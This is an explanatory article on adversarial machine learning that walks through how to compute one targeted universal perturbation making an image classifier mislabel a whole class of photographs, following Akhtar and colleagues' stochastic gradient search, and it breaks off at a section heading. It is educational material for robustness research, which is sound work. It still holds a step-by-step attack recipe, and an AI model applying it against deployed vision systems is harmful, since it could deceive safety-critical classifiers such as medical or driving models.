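# Stochastic gradient search for a perturbation that moves a whole distribution of images to one target class

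## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier output a wrong label. A photograph of an ostrich may look the same to a person after the change, while the classifier's label switches to "zebra". Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, but a smaller line of research looks for one perturbation that works on nearly every image in a population, such as all photographs or all photographs of ostriches. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) also lets the attacker choose the wrong label. Its method repeatedly draws a random batch of images, finds the direction in pixel space that raises the chosen label's average log-probability over the batch, and moves the perturbation a small step in that direction.

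### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels enters a classifier as a list of 150,528 numbers, one for the red, green and blue value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The network passes the list through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Its last layer produces one real number per class, called a logit. A larger logit means more support for that class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

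pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. The results are positive and add up to one, and the classifier outputs the class with the largest value. For three classes with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They are called probabilities by convention and need not match how often the model is right. Attacked models often assign very high probabilities to their wrong labels.

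Training usually measures how wrong an output is by its cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the correct distribution over classes. For a labelled photograph, q puts all its probability on the label, so the cross-entropy reduces to minus the log-probability of the label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write this loss as J(X, y) = −log p(y | X). In the toy model, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the label and 2.41 if the third is.

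Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the given label, whether or not that label is correct. Lowering the cross-entropy for "zebra" therefore raises the log-probability of "zebra", so an attacker can use the training cost function unchanged and replace the correct label with the one they want.

### The cost surface and the input gradient

The cost depends on the weights, the image and the label. In training, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the cost while the images and labels stay fixed. An attack instead changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. The cost surface is the cost as a function of the pixel values, for fixed weights and a given label. It has one horizontal direction per pixel value, so each image is a point, and the height at that point is the cost.

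Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the two problems into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss L largest while the weights θ stay fixed. The outer minimisation trains the model to withstand this attack.

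The input gradient is the derivative of the cost with respect to the pixels. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the cost changes as that value goes up. As a whole it points in the direction of steepest increase. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the weight gradients in training, supplies this one too, for the price of one backward pass. For the log-probability of a target class t, the chain rule gives

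∇ₓ log pₜ = ∇ₓ zₜ − Σₖ pₖ ∇ₓ zₖ

A step along this direction pushes the target's logit up and pushes every logit down in proportion to its class's current probability. If the model gives "ostrich" nearly all the probability, almost all of the downward push is on the ostrich logit, and the step removes evidence for an ostrich as much as it adds evidence for a zebra. The gradient also shrinks towards zero as pₜ approaches one, so an image that already gets the target label with near certainty contributes little to an average over a batch.

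The starting point made little difference to how well gradient searches did in tests by Mądry and colleagues. This is surprising because a gradient describes the loss surface only near one point, and a deep network's surface is so irregular that a search could easily get stuck. They started searches from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different maxima, in directions nearly at right angles to one another, but the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. The tests used MNIST and CIFAR10, two collections of very small images, and perturbed one image at a time, so they only indirectly support a search for a perturbation that must work on thousands of photographs at once.

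### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker must know

Attacks limit the norm of the perturbation, because a perturbation of unlimited size could replace the picture of an ostrich with one of a zebra. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ bound of 15 lets every pixel value change by up to 15 on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ2 bound limits the combined size of the changes, so a perturbation can change some pixels a lot if it changes others very little.

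Typical ℓ2 bounds look large only because the changes add up over so many pixels. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used bounds of 10 (ℓ∞) and 2,000 (ℓ2), and reported average norms of about 250 and 50,000 for the images themselves, so each bound was 4% of the corresponding average. Akhtar and colleagues allowed 15 and 4,500, or 6% and 9% of the same averages. An ℓ2 length of 4,500, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each value by between 11 and 12. Both groups meant their bounds to keep the pattern hard to see.

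An attacker needs access to the model's weights, called white-box access, to compute the input gradient. The search of Akhtar and colleagues requires this access, but the attacker can then apply the finished perturbation without it, by adding the perturbation to a new image and clipping the result to the legal range of pixel values. An image-specific attack must use the model to solve a new optimisation problem for every image.

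An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label and accepts any other label that results, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on one chosen label, the target class. The difference hardly matters with ten very different classes. But ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, and Kurakin and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack there may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

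The usual score is the fooling ratio, whose definition depends on the type of attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose attack is untargeted, define it as the share of images whose predicted label changes. Akhtar and colleagues define it as the share of source-class images that the model assigns to the target class, such as photographs of ostriches classified as zebras. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the label changes to any of the 999 others, while a targeted attack must produce one specific label, so a fooling ratio of 80% is much harder to reach with a targeted attack. The two kinds of ratio should not be compared directly.

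### From single images to universal perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change with the smallest ℓ2 length that gave an image a label of their choosing. Their search used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that here keeps the pixel values within their legal range. This method got AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The first attack on a deep network was therefore targeted, but it handled one image at a time and required a lot of computation.

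A much cheaper attack followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated the cost surface by a flat plane at the image and asked which perturbation within an ℓ∞ bound of ε climbs that plane fastest. The answer is to move every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry:

x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

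This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient. On MNIST, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, it made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, a stronger model, got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They argue that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m. Moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of values even though none moves by more than ε. With 150,528 values, weights of size 0.001 and a change of one grey level per value, the output shifts by about 150. A random pattern of the same strength would typically shift it by about 0.4, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. On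 this account, a perturbation's effect depends far more on its direction than on its size.

The linear approximation is good close to the image and gets worse further away. Mądry and colleagues found that as the permitted perturbation size grows, successful perturbations line up less with the gradient at the original image, and some even point against it. This is a good reason to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this with their basic iterative method, which changes each pixel value by 1 per step and then clips the image back into the ℓ∞ bound. With a bound of 16, the method takes 20 steps.

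They also built a targeted version, which steps along the sign of the gradient of the log-probability of the class that the model rates least likely for the image. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step method cut the accuracy of the Inception-V3 network roughly in half even at the smallest bounds, but the attack barely grew stronger until the bound reached 32. The targeted iterative method made the network misclassify most images at fairly small bounds. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a misclassification rate above 99% for this iterative targeted attack, counting any wrong label and not only the target.

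Mądry and colleagues treated the multi-step attack as an instance of a standard technique for constrained optimisation, projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each round takes a step of size α, and the projection Π maps the result to the nearest point inside the norm bound. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes the basic iterative method as the ℓ∞ version of this procedure.

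All of these attacks compute a perturbation for a single image. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead computed one perturbation for many images. They went through 10,000 ImageNet training images, and whenever the current perturbation left an image's label unchanged, they found the smallest additional change that would move the image across a decision boundary, added it to the perturbation, and projected the result back into the norm bound. With an ℓ∞ bound of 10, the final perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels on the validation set, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Although the attack was untargeted, most images ended up in a few dominant classes.

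### The targeted attack of 2019 to 2021

A group at the University of Western Australia extended this work to a chosen target label. Their preprint *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search for decision boundaries with stochastic gradient steps on the target's log-probability. It restricted the images to one source class and added a term to limit leakage, the unintended relabelling of images from other classes. *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, used nearly the same search on images from all classes, but studied the resulting pattern as a picture of what the model associates with a label.

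The 2021 article joins the two halves. The dblp bibliography lists it as Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2022) because *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* printed it that year. Its main ImageNet fooling ratios are identical to those in the 2019 preprint, so they are the same measurements rather than a replication. Akhtar and colleagues credit Hayes and Danezis with earlier generative networks that could produce targeted universal perturbations, though without a source class or any control of leakage.

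The experiments use two collections of images. ImageNet dates from 2009, and its validation set has 50 photographs for each class, so in a test on one source class a single image is worth two percentage points of fooling ratio. VGG-Face2, from 2018, is a large set of face photographs with a person's identity as the label. Four networks recur, and the group took public copies of their trained weights from the Keras software library:

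- VGG-16 (2014) is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image.
- ResNet-50 (2016) is a deeper network with shortcut connections that skip over layers. A second copy, trained on VGG-Face2, serves for the face experiments.
- Inception-V3 (2016) runs filters of several sizes side by side.
- MobileNet-V2 (2018) is a small network for phones and similar devices.

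These models were commonly used for testing in 2019. They are now eight to twelve years old, and their fooling ratios describe convolutional classifiers of that generation.

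## One image or a distribution of images: how the objective changes

In mathematical terms, an image-specific attacker picks a function p(x) that assigns a perturbation to each image x. An attacker who wants one perturbation for a whole image distribution has to make do with a constant. Suppose that both want the same target class t from the same model, under the same norm bound η. For one image x, the problem is

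max over p(x) of log P(t | x + p(x)), where ‖p(x)‖ ≤ η

and for images drawn from a distribution D, it is

max over p of E[ log P(t | x + p) ], where ‖p‖ ≤ η

Here P(t | x + p) is the probability that the model gives to the target class after the attacker adds the perturbation and clips the pixel values, and E is the average over D. In the first problem the attacker sees the image before choosing the perturbation, but in the second the attacker must choose a perturbation that will work on later images that the search did not use.

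An attacker can't average the loss over every image in a distribution, so in practice the attacker averages over a sample. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) turns projected gradient descent into a universal attack by replacing the loss on one image with the mean loss over a set of images. If the set is large, the attack draws a new random subset at each step. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) makes the same substitution for models that work on Wi-Fi signals. The change takes a line or two of code, but it makes the problem much harder, because a direction that helps with one image may hurt with another.

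### From one image to all images

Attacking one image and attacking a distribution of images are the ends of a range. In their 2019 preprint, Akhtar and colleagues require that the model output the target class with at least a given probability on images from one source class. If the source class contains only one image, this becomes the ordinary targeted attack and the probability is no longer needed. If the attacker ignores the true labels and accepts any wrong output, it becomes the untargeted universal perturbation of 2016. Perturbations for a handful of classes lie in between, as does the version the same group uses to inspect models, which keeps the target class but draws images from all classes.

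The distribution need not be based on class labels. *UniAda* (2026), an attack on systems that drive a car from camera images, uses the images from one driving record. Frames from a single drive have much more in common than photographs of a thousand kinds of object, so the perturbation has to work across less varied images.

The distribution also determines how much each kind of image counts in the average. If nine in ten images show dogs, the best perturbation is mostly fitted to dogs, and it can do badly on the other images without changing the average much.

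A universal attack requires the attacker to fix the perturbation before averaging over images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the risk of a targeted attack for one pair of source and target classes, for one target averaged over all sources, and for all pairs. These averages can cover every class in the dataset, but the attacker still tailors a perturbation to each image, so they measure how often tailored perturbations succeed.

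### Any wrong label or one chosen label

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation v by two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, the probability is over images from the distribution, and δ is the share of images the attacker is willing to leave unfooled. Neither condition includes a target class, so a change to any other label counts as fooling the classifier.

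The freedom to accept any wrong label helps the attacker a lot. In experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, most of the images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, although the search did not specify them. The researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere. An untargeted search can drift towards such labels, while a targeted search has to reach the label the attacker chose, however small or remote its region is.

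If an image did not already have the target label, changing its label to the target also counts as an untargeted success. On such images, the best targeted fooling ratio therefore cannot exceed the best untargeted one under the same bound.

The untargeted ratio rises even when a perturbation corrects an image that the model had misclassified, as Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training*. They report the model's accuracy instead. A targeted ratio avoids this problem as long as the target differs from the true class.

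### Why a shared perturbation cannot beat tailored ones

Write f(x, p) for the attacker's score on image x with perturbation p. The score can be the log-probability of the target class, or simply 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 if it does not. For any image and any allowed p,

f(x, p) ≤ max over q of f(x, q)

because p is itself one of the candidates q. Averaging both sides over the distribution gives

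E[ f(x, p) ] ≤ E[ max over q of f(x, q) ]

The right-hand side does not depend on p, so the inequality also holds for the best p:

max over p of E[ f(x, p) ] ≤ E[ max over p of f(x, p) ]

The left side is the best result that one shared perturbation can achieve, and the right side is the average result when each image gets its own best perturbation. The two are equal only if a single perturbation is the best choice for almost every image.

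Mummadi and colleagues prove the same result for the untargeted loss and add a lower bound: the best universal attack is at least as damaging as no attack, because the attacker can always choose the zero perturbation. They also cover the cases between tailored and universal attacks by dividing a batch of images into groups of s, with one perturbation per group. When s = 1, this is the tailored attack. Each time s doubles, two groups that had separate perturbations must share one, so the highest loss the attacker can reach falls or stays the same.

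A small example shows what sharing costs. Suppose there are two images and three allowed perturbations, with these target probabilities:

| Perturbation | Image 1 | Image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An image-specific attacker uses a on the first image and b on the second, for an average target-class probability of 0.9. An attacker who must use one perturbation for both should choose c, even though it isn't the best choice for either image. Average log-probability gives the same ranking with wider gaps. The image-specific attack scores −0.11, c scores −0.51, and a or b used on both images scores −1.20.

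Solving each image separately and combining the answers may therefore miss the best shared perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried two such shortcuts on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. In one, they reused a perturbation tailored to a single random image. In the other, they added up the tailored perturbations for every image in the sample. Both changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation, which changed 85% of labels at an ℓ2 length of 2,000.

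Using one perturbation for many images also limits what it can do to each image. Mummadi and colleagues compared a perturbation tailored to one image with a universal one, on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The tailored perturbation added structure from the target scene and also weakened existing edges, such as those of windowsills. A universal perturbation cannot erase edges whose positions are unknown in advance, and theirs instead added stronger patterns of the target. They illustrate this with one image, on a network already trained to resist universal perturbations, so it is more a plausible mechanism than a measured effect. A perturbation for a single source class, such as ostriches, may fall between the two, because photographs of that class share features that it can suppress.

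The inequality compares the best perturbations for the same images under the same bound. Real searches find good perturbations but not necessarily the best ones, so a careful universal search could still beat a crude one-step attack on single images.

### The fooling ratio and the mean log-probability

The attacker wants a high fooling ratio, and Akhtar and colleagues state their problem that way. Their algorithm instead maximizes the mean log-probability and uses the fooling ratio only to decide when to stop. The fooling ratio can't guide the search because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It is a count, and a very small change to the perturbation usually flips no labels.

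The two measures can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Suppose that perturbation d gives four images target probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001, while perturbation e gives all four a target probability of 0.45 and a single rival class the other 0.55. The mean log-probability is −1.73 for d, almost entirely because of the fourth image's −6.91, and −0.80 for e, so the search ranks e higher. But d fools three of the four images, while e fools none because the rival class is more probable on every image.

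Maximising the mean probability would get this case right, with 0.74 for d against 0.45 for e. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If the model gives an ostrich a one-in-a-million chance of being a zebra, the gradient of that probability is a million times smaller than the gradient of the log-probability. Most images have a target probability roughly this low when a targeted search begins, so the search would hardly move. Using the logarithm keeps the gradient large enough to make progress, but it also gives a lot of weight to images that the perturbation may never fool.

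Untargeted searches have the opposite problem because they maximise the cross-entropy on the original label, which has no upper limit. An image the model already misclassifies can keep raising the average indefinitely. Shafahi and colleagues note that a perturbation could in principle maximise the mean loss by fooling the model on a single image. Mummadi and colleagues describe a winner-takes-all tendency, in which some images end up confidently misclassified and others stay correct. Both groups cap the loss per image. On Inception-V3, Shafahi and colleagues got a stronger attack with a cap of 9 than with no cap.

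Capping each image's loss would also fix the four-image example. With a cap of 2, the mean loss is 0.51 for d and 0.80 for e, which ranks d above e. However, an image whose loss is above the cap contributes no gradient, and a cap of 2 excludes every image whose target probability is below about 0.14. At the start of a targeted search, that may be all of them. Mummadi and colleagues used no cap in their targeted attacks.

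Another option is to score the margin between the target and the most likely other class. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey*, give a loss of this type that Hayes and Danezis used for targeted universal perturbations. It subtracts the target's log-probability from the highest log-probability among the other classes. The result is positive when the perturbation fails, as e does on every image, with a value of +0.20 each time. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) uses an untargeted version to find one perturbation for a single class of handwritten digits. It puts a floor under the loss so that the optimiser stops working on images it has already fooled by a comfortable margin. The floor does not change the loss on images like the fourth one in the example, so they still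 count in full.

It is hard to say how much the mismatch matters in practice. Akhtar and colleagues often saw high confidence in the target class on their perturbed images, which looks more like the results for the first three images under d than any result under e. Their stopping rule also offers some protection, because e has a fooling ratio of 0%, so the search would continue.

### What each attack demands of the attacker

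An image-specific attack needs the exact image in advance, and this may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a laboratory. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested what happens as the attacker knows less. Their model sorts small images of stained tissue into nine classes. An attacker who has a digital copy of a patient's image can tailor a perturbation to it. One who knows only the tissue class can use a perturbation for that class, and one who knows neither needs a perturbation for all images. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 97.37%. The attacks reduced it as follows:

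| One perturbation for | Accuracy on images used in the search | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| each image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| each tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| all images | 14.10% | 12.27% |

On the images used in the search, the attack gets weaker as more images share a perturbation, as expected from the inequality. On unseen images the order is reversed, with the tailored perturbations almost useless and the universal one working about as well as before. All three attacks are untargeted, but they differ in more than scope. For the universal one, Wang and colleagues used a loss that pushes the model's internal features away from their original values instead of raising the cross-entropy. They also regularised that search to help the perturbation work on other models, which weakened it on the model under attack. The scope of the perturbation therefore only partly explains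 the last row.

A universal attacker doesn't know the image in advance, so they collect a sample of similar ones. The sample can be fairly small. With only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues still changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images on GoogLeNet. Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack on Inception-V3 became much stronger once the sample had more images than there were classes. In the pathology tests, 900 images worked about as well as 100,000. The source-class attack of Akhtar and colleagues needs a second sample, from the other classes, to limit leakage. Methods that Chaubey and colleagues call data-independent need no images at all, but Shafahi and colleagues describe the perturbations these methods produce as slightly weaker.

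The universal attacker does nearly all the computing beforehand. Akhtar and colleagues run at least 100 steps on batches of 64 images and then at least 100 on batches of 128, for a total of at least 19,200 image gradients. A tailored attack with 20 steps per image reaches 19,200 gradients after 960 images, so tailoring takes less computation for a handful of images. The universal attack is more useful when there are many images, or when there is no time to compute anything once the image arrives, as with live video. Shafahi and colleagues add the case of an attacker who wants to wait until they are in the field to decide which object to disguise.

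A perturbation shared across images usually has to be larger than one tailored to a single image. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet used an ℓ∞ bound of 10, while tailored untargeted perturbations of size 2 are often enough to do considerable damage. The gap looks wider in the ℓ2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to fool a typical image, roughly √d times the length of the smallest tailored one, where d is the number of pixel values. With 150,528 values, √d is 388, so the smallest tailored perturbation has a length of about 50, compared with 2,000 for the universal one. This comparison overstates the difference, because the tailored perturbation only just reaches the decision boundary, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose 2,000 as a ceiling and did not look for the smallest universal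 perturbation that works.

The street-scene experiments of Mummadi and colleagues provide the fairest comparison between single-image and universal perturbations for targeted attacks. They looked for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that makes the network output one fixed, unrelated scene, with at least 95% of the pixels matching. On an undefended network, the universal perturbation needed a size of 19.9. In their figures, a perturbation tailored to a single image needed a little under 3, so the universal one was about seven times as large. An untargeted universal perturbation on the same network needed only 8.5, which gives some idea of how much requiring a specific target adds. These sizes are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller perturbations. The ratio may well be different for a classifier that outputs a single label, since this network labels half a million pixels per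 image.

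## The search procedure, step by step

The search of Akhtar and colleagues is a loop that refines one pattern, p, a little at a time. The attacker supplies the classifier, photographs from the source class, photographs from other classes, the target label, a norm bound η, a batch size b and the fooling ratio at which to stop. The pattern starts at zero, and so do two running averages, m and u, which summarise past gradients. Each iteration goes as follows:

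1. Draw b/2 random images from the source class and b/2 from the other classes.
2. Subtract p from every image and clip the result to the range from 0 to 255.
3. Compute the input gradient of the cross-entropy J for every image, with the target label for the source images and the true label for the others.
4. Divide the mean length of the source gradients by the mean length of the other gradients to get a factor a.
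5. Combine the two groups: g = ½ (mean source gradient + a × mean other gradient).
6. Update the running averages entry by entry: m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g and u ← 0.999 u + 0.001 g².
7. Compute r = c · m / √u, again entry by entry, where the number c makes up for the averages having started at zero.
8. Divide r by its largest absolute entry and add the result to p.
9. Project p back into the norm bound.

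### Why the search subtracts the pattern

Step 8 adds gradients to p, but step 2 subtracts p from the images, so the images move against the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. Suppose that raising one pixel value by 1 would raise the loss for "zebra" by 0.02. The gradient entry is positive, so p goes up at that pixel. Subtracting p then makes the image darker there, and each decrease of 1 in the pixel value lowers the loss by about 0.02. The formulas in the previous section add the perturbation to the image, so the perturbation in those formulas is −p.

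The formal justification is Lemma 4.1 of the 2021 article. For an image s and a label ℓ, it states that the log-probability of ℓ increases in the direction

d = −∇J(s, ℓ) / ‖∇J(s, ℓ)‖∞

The proof is short. With a single label, the cross-entropy is J(s, ℓ) = −log P(ℓ | s), so the gradient of the log-probability is −∇J. For a small step α along d, a linear approximation gives

log P(ℓ | s + αd) ≈ log P(ℓ | s) − α d · ∇J = log P(ℓ | s) + α ‖∇J‖₂² / ‖∇J‖∞

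The last term is positive unless the gradient is zero, and for a small enough α it is larger than the approximation error. Dividing by the largest entry changes the length of the step but not its direction.

The lemma does not specify how small α must be. If the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved, the log-probability is certain to rise for any α below 2‖∇J‖∞ / L. The algorithm always changes the pixel with the largest update by one grey level, which corresponds to α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues do not check this value against any such limit and rely instead on the search working in practice.

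The lemma also concerns one image, while the search moves many images in the same direction. Let the images in a batch have gradients g₁, …, gₙ with mean ḡ. A small step against ḡ changes the log-probability of image i by about α gᵢ · ḡ. These changes average α‖ḡ‖², which is never negative, but the log-probability of a single image can still fall. If three images have gradients of 1, 1 and −0.5 at the only pixel that matters, the mean is 0.5, and the step raises the log-probability of the first two images and lowers that of the third.

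The actual step departs further from the lemma because it includes gradients from other classes, which may work against the attack, and gradients from earlier iterations, which may conflict with those from the current batch. Dividing by √u does not cause this problem, because multiplying each entry of a gradient by a positive number still gives a direction that lowers the cost function.

Clipping adds a small inaccuracy. If a pixel is already at 255, making it brighter has no effect, but the algorithm takes the gradient at the clipped image as if the pixel could still get brighter. This probably matters little for a shared perturbation, since a pixel that is fully white in one photograph is rarely white in most of the others.

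### The half-batch from other classes

The images from other classes limit leakage. The search computes their gradients using the true label, so moving against those gradients makes the model more confident in the correct class, such as "jellyfish" for an image of a jellyfish.

This gradient mostly acts on images whose original label has become less likely, such as a perturbed jellyfish that the model now labels "zebra". If the model is still nearly certain of "jellyfish", the gradient is close to zero. The source images start the search with large gradients because the model gives the target class a tiny probability for them.

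The two groups can therefore have gradients of very different lengths, and the factor a corrects for that. If the source gradients have a mean length of 2 and the others a mean length of 0.05, a is 40, and after scaling both groups have a mean length of 2.

Equal mean lengths do not guarantee equal influence, though, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. The mean of 64 gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they are identical, but only 1/8 if they are at right angles to one another. The source images share a subject and a target label, while the other images come from up to 999 classes and each has its own label. The source gradients therefore probably point in more similar directions, in which case the search puts more weight on fooling the model than on limiting leakage.

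Akhtar and colleagues use images from other classes only if the model classifies them correctly with at least 60% confidence. They do this to save computation, because fewer images are then needed for useful gradients. They do not filter the source images.

### Running averages and the size of the step

Every batch gives a slightly different gradient, and the running averages smooth out the differences. In m, the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. In u, the weights on the squared gradients shrink much more slowly. Both averages, and the constants 0.9 and 0.999, come from Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba published in 2014 for training networks. The attack uses them to update pixel values instead of a network's weights.

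The ratio m/√u measures how consistent the gradient has been at each pixel. If the gradient keeps the same sign, m and √u are similar in size once c has corrected them. If the sign keeps flipping, the positive and negative gradients cancel in m, but their squares add up in u, so the ratio is close to zero. The ratio hardly depends on the strength of the gradient, so a pixel whose gradient is always 0.001 moves as far as one whose gradient is always 10.

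The correction c deals with a bias in early iterations. Written out, m after t iterations is 0.1 Σ 0.9ᵗ⁻ⁱ gᵢ, so if the gradients have a constant mean, the expected value of m is only 1 − 0.9ᵗ times that mean. After one iteration this is 10%. The same reasoning applies to u with 0.999, and together they give

c = √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Akhtar and colleagues start the main part of their search from a perturbation that already works fairly well, and they included the correction to keep biased early steps from spoiling it. But the correction has no effect in the algorithm as printed, because it multiplies every entry of r by the same number, which cancels when step 8 divides r by its largest entry. Adam has no such division, so the correction does change its step length.

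To see how the averages work, suppose an image has only two pixels, and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.1) in the first iteration and (0.4, −0.1) in the second. The two batches give the same gradient for the first pixel and opposite gradients for the second.

| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.1) |
| m | (0.04, 0.01) | (0.076, −0.001) |
| √u | (0.0126, 0.0032) | (0.0179, 0.0045) |
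| Step | (1, 1) | (1, −0.053) |
| p | (1, 1) | (2, 0.947) |

The first step moves both pixels by a full grey level, although the gradient at the second pixel is four times weaker. After one iteration, m is 0.1 g and √u is about 0.032 |g|, so for any gradient their ratio has the same size at every pixel and only its sign varies. The search therefore begins with a fast gradient sign step, computed on a batch instead of a single image.

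In the second iteration, the first pixel moves by another full level, but the second moves back by only about a twentieth of a level. If the batches kept alternating, the second pixel's moves would shrink to about that size in both directions.

A search that always used the sign of the current gradient would move the second pixel up by 1 and then down by 1 for as long as the batches alternated. The running averages improve on this only over more iterations. After two iterations, the sign-based search looks better because the pixel is back at zero, while the running averages have left it at 0.947 on the evidence of a single batch.

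Akhtar and colleagues decided against taking the sign of r in step 8 because √u is always positive and so doesn't affect the sign. Dividing r by its largest entry keeps the differences between pixels and still limits the step to one grey level.

Sign steps also fail to converge on some simple convex problems, yet most gradient attacks use them, according to *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025). Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 1 for three batches out of four and −5 for the fourth. The mean is −0.5, so p should decrease at that pixel, but a sign rule increases it three times out of four. Averaging the gradients before rescaling them, as m does, gets the direction right on average.

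### How much the running averages help

In their 2019 preprint, Akhtar and colleagues tested the search with and without the running averages, m and u. They plotted the results for one pair of classes, airship to school bus, on MobileNet-V2, with a target fooling ratio of 99% and a limit of 450 iterations. They found that both averages clearly reduced the number of iterations needed, and reported similar behaviour in their other experiments.

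A comparison by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the exact form of the step matters less. They computed untargeted universal perturbations from 5,000 CIFAR10 images for a network with a normal accuracy of 95.2%, using an ℓ∞ bound of 8 and four different update rules:

| Update rule | Accuracy on perturbed test images |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 42.56% |
| Gradient with momentum | 13.08% |
| Adam | 13.30% |
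| Sign of the gradient | 13.79% |

Momentum alone did as well as Adam, and the sign rule came within a percentage point of both. Plain gradient steps did much worse, possibly because nothing fixes their length and they were too short. Adam and the sign rule, which both rescale the gradient, converged faster and were less sensitive to the step size.

Akhtar and colleagues set the length of every step, so their search would avoid this problem even without the running averages. Together, the two experiments suggest that the averages reduce the number of iterations but that a simpler rule might produce an equally strong perturbation. This evidence is indirect, because Shafahi and colleagues used small images and an untargeted attack, which is easier than a targeted one.

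### Staying inside the norm bound

For the ℓ∞ bound, the projection cuts off every entry of p that exceeds the limit:

p ← sign(p) · min(|p|, η)

With η = 15, an entry of 15.6 becomes 15 and an entry of 9 stays as it is. For the ℓ2 bound, the projection shrinks the whole pattern:

p ← min(1, η / ‖p‖₂) · p

If p has a length of 4,600 and the ℓ2 bound is 4,500, projection shrinks every entry by about 2%. Older parts of the pattern therefore fade unless new gradients reinforce them. With the ℓ∞ bound, they stay until later gradients push them back. Akhtar and colleagues also run the search without projection when they want to inspect a model instead of attacking it.

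The search can reach either bound quickly. No entry of p changes by more than 1 per iteration, so p needs at least 15 iterations to reach an ℓ∞ bound of 15. A step that changes all 150,528 entries by 1 has an ℓ2 norm of about 388, so p needs at least 12 iterations to reach an ℓ2 bound of 4,500. Real searches take longer because most steps after the first are smaller, but a run of 200 iterations leaves plenty of time to adjust p after it reaches the bound.

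The step size never shrinks, so the perturbation does not converge. Every iteration pushes at least one pixel value by a full grey level. The final perturbation therefore depends partly on the stopping rule.

### The two-stage run

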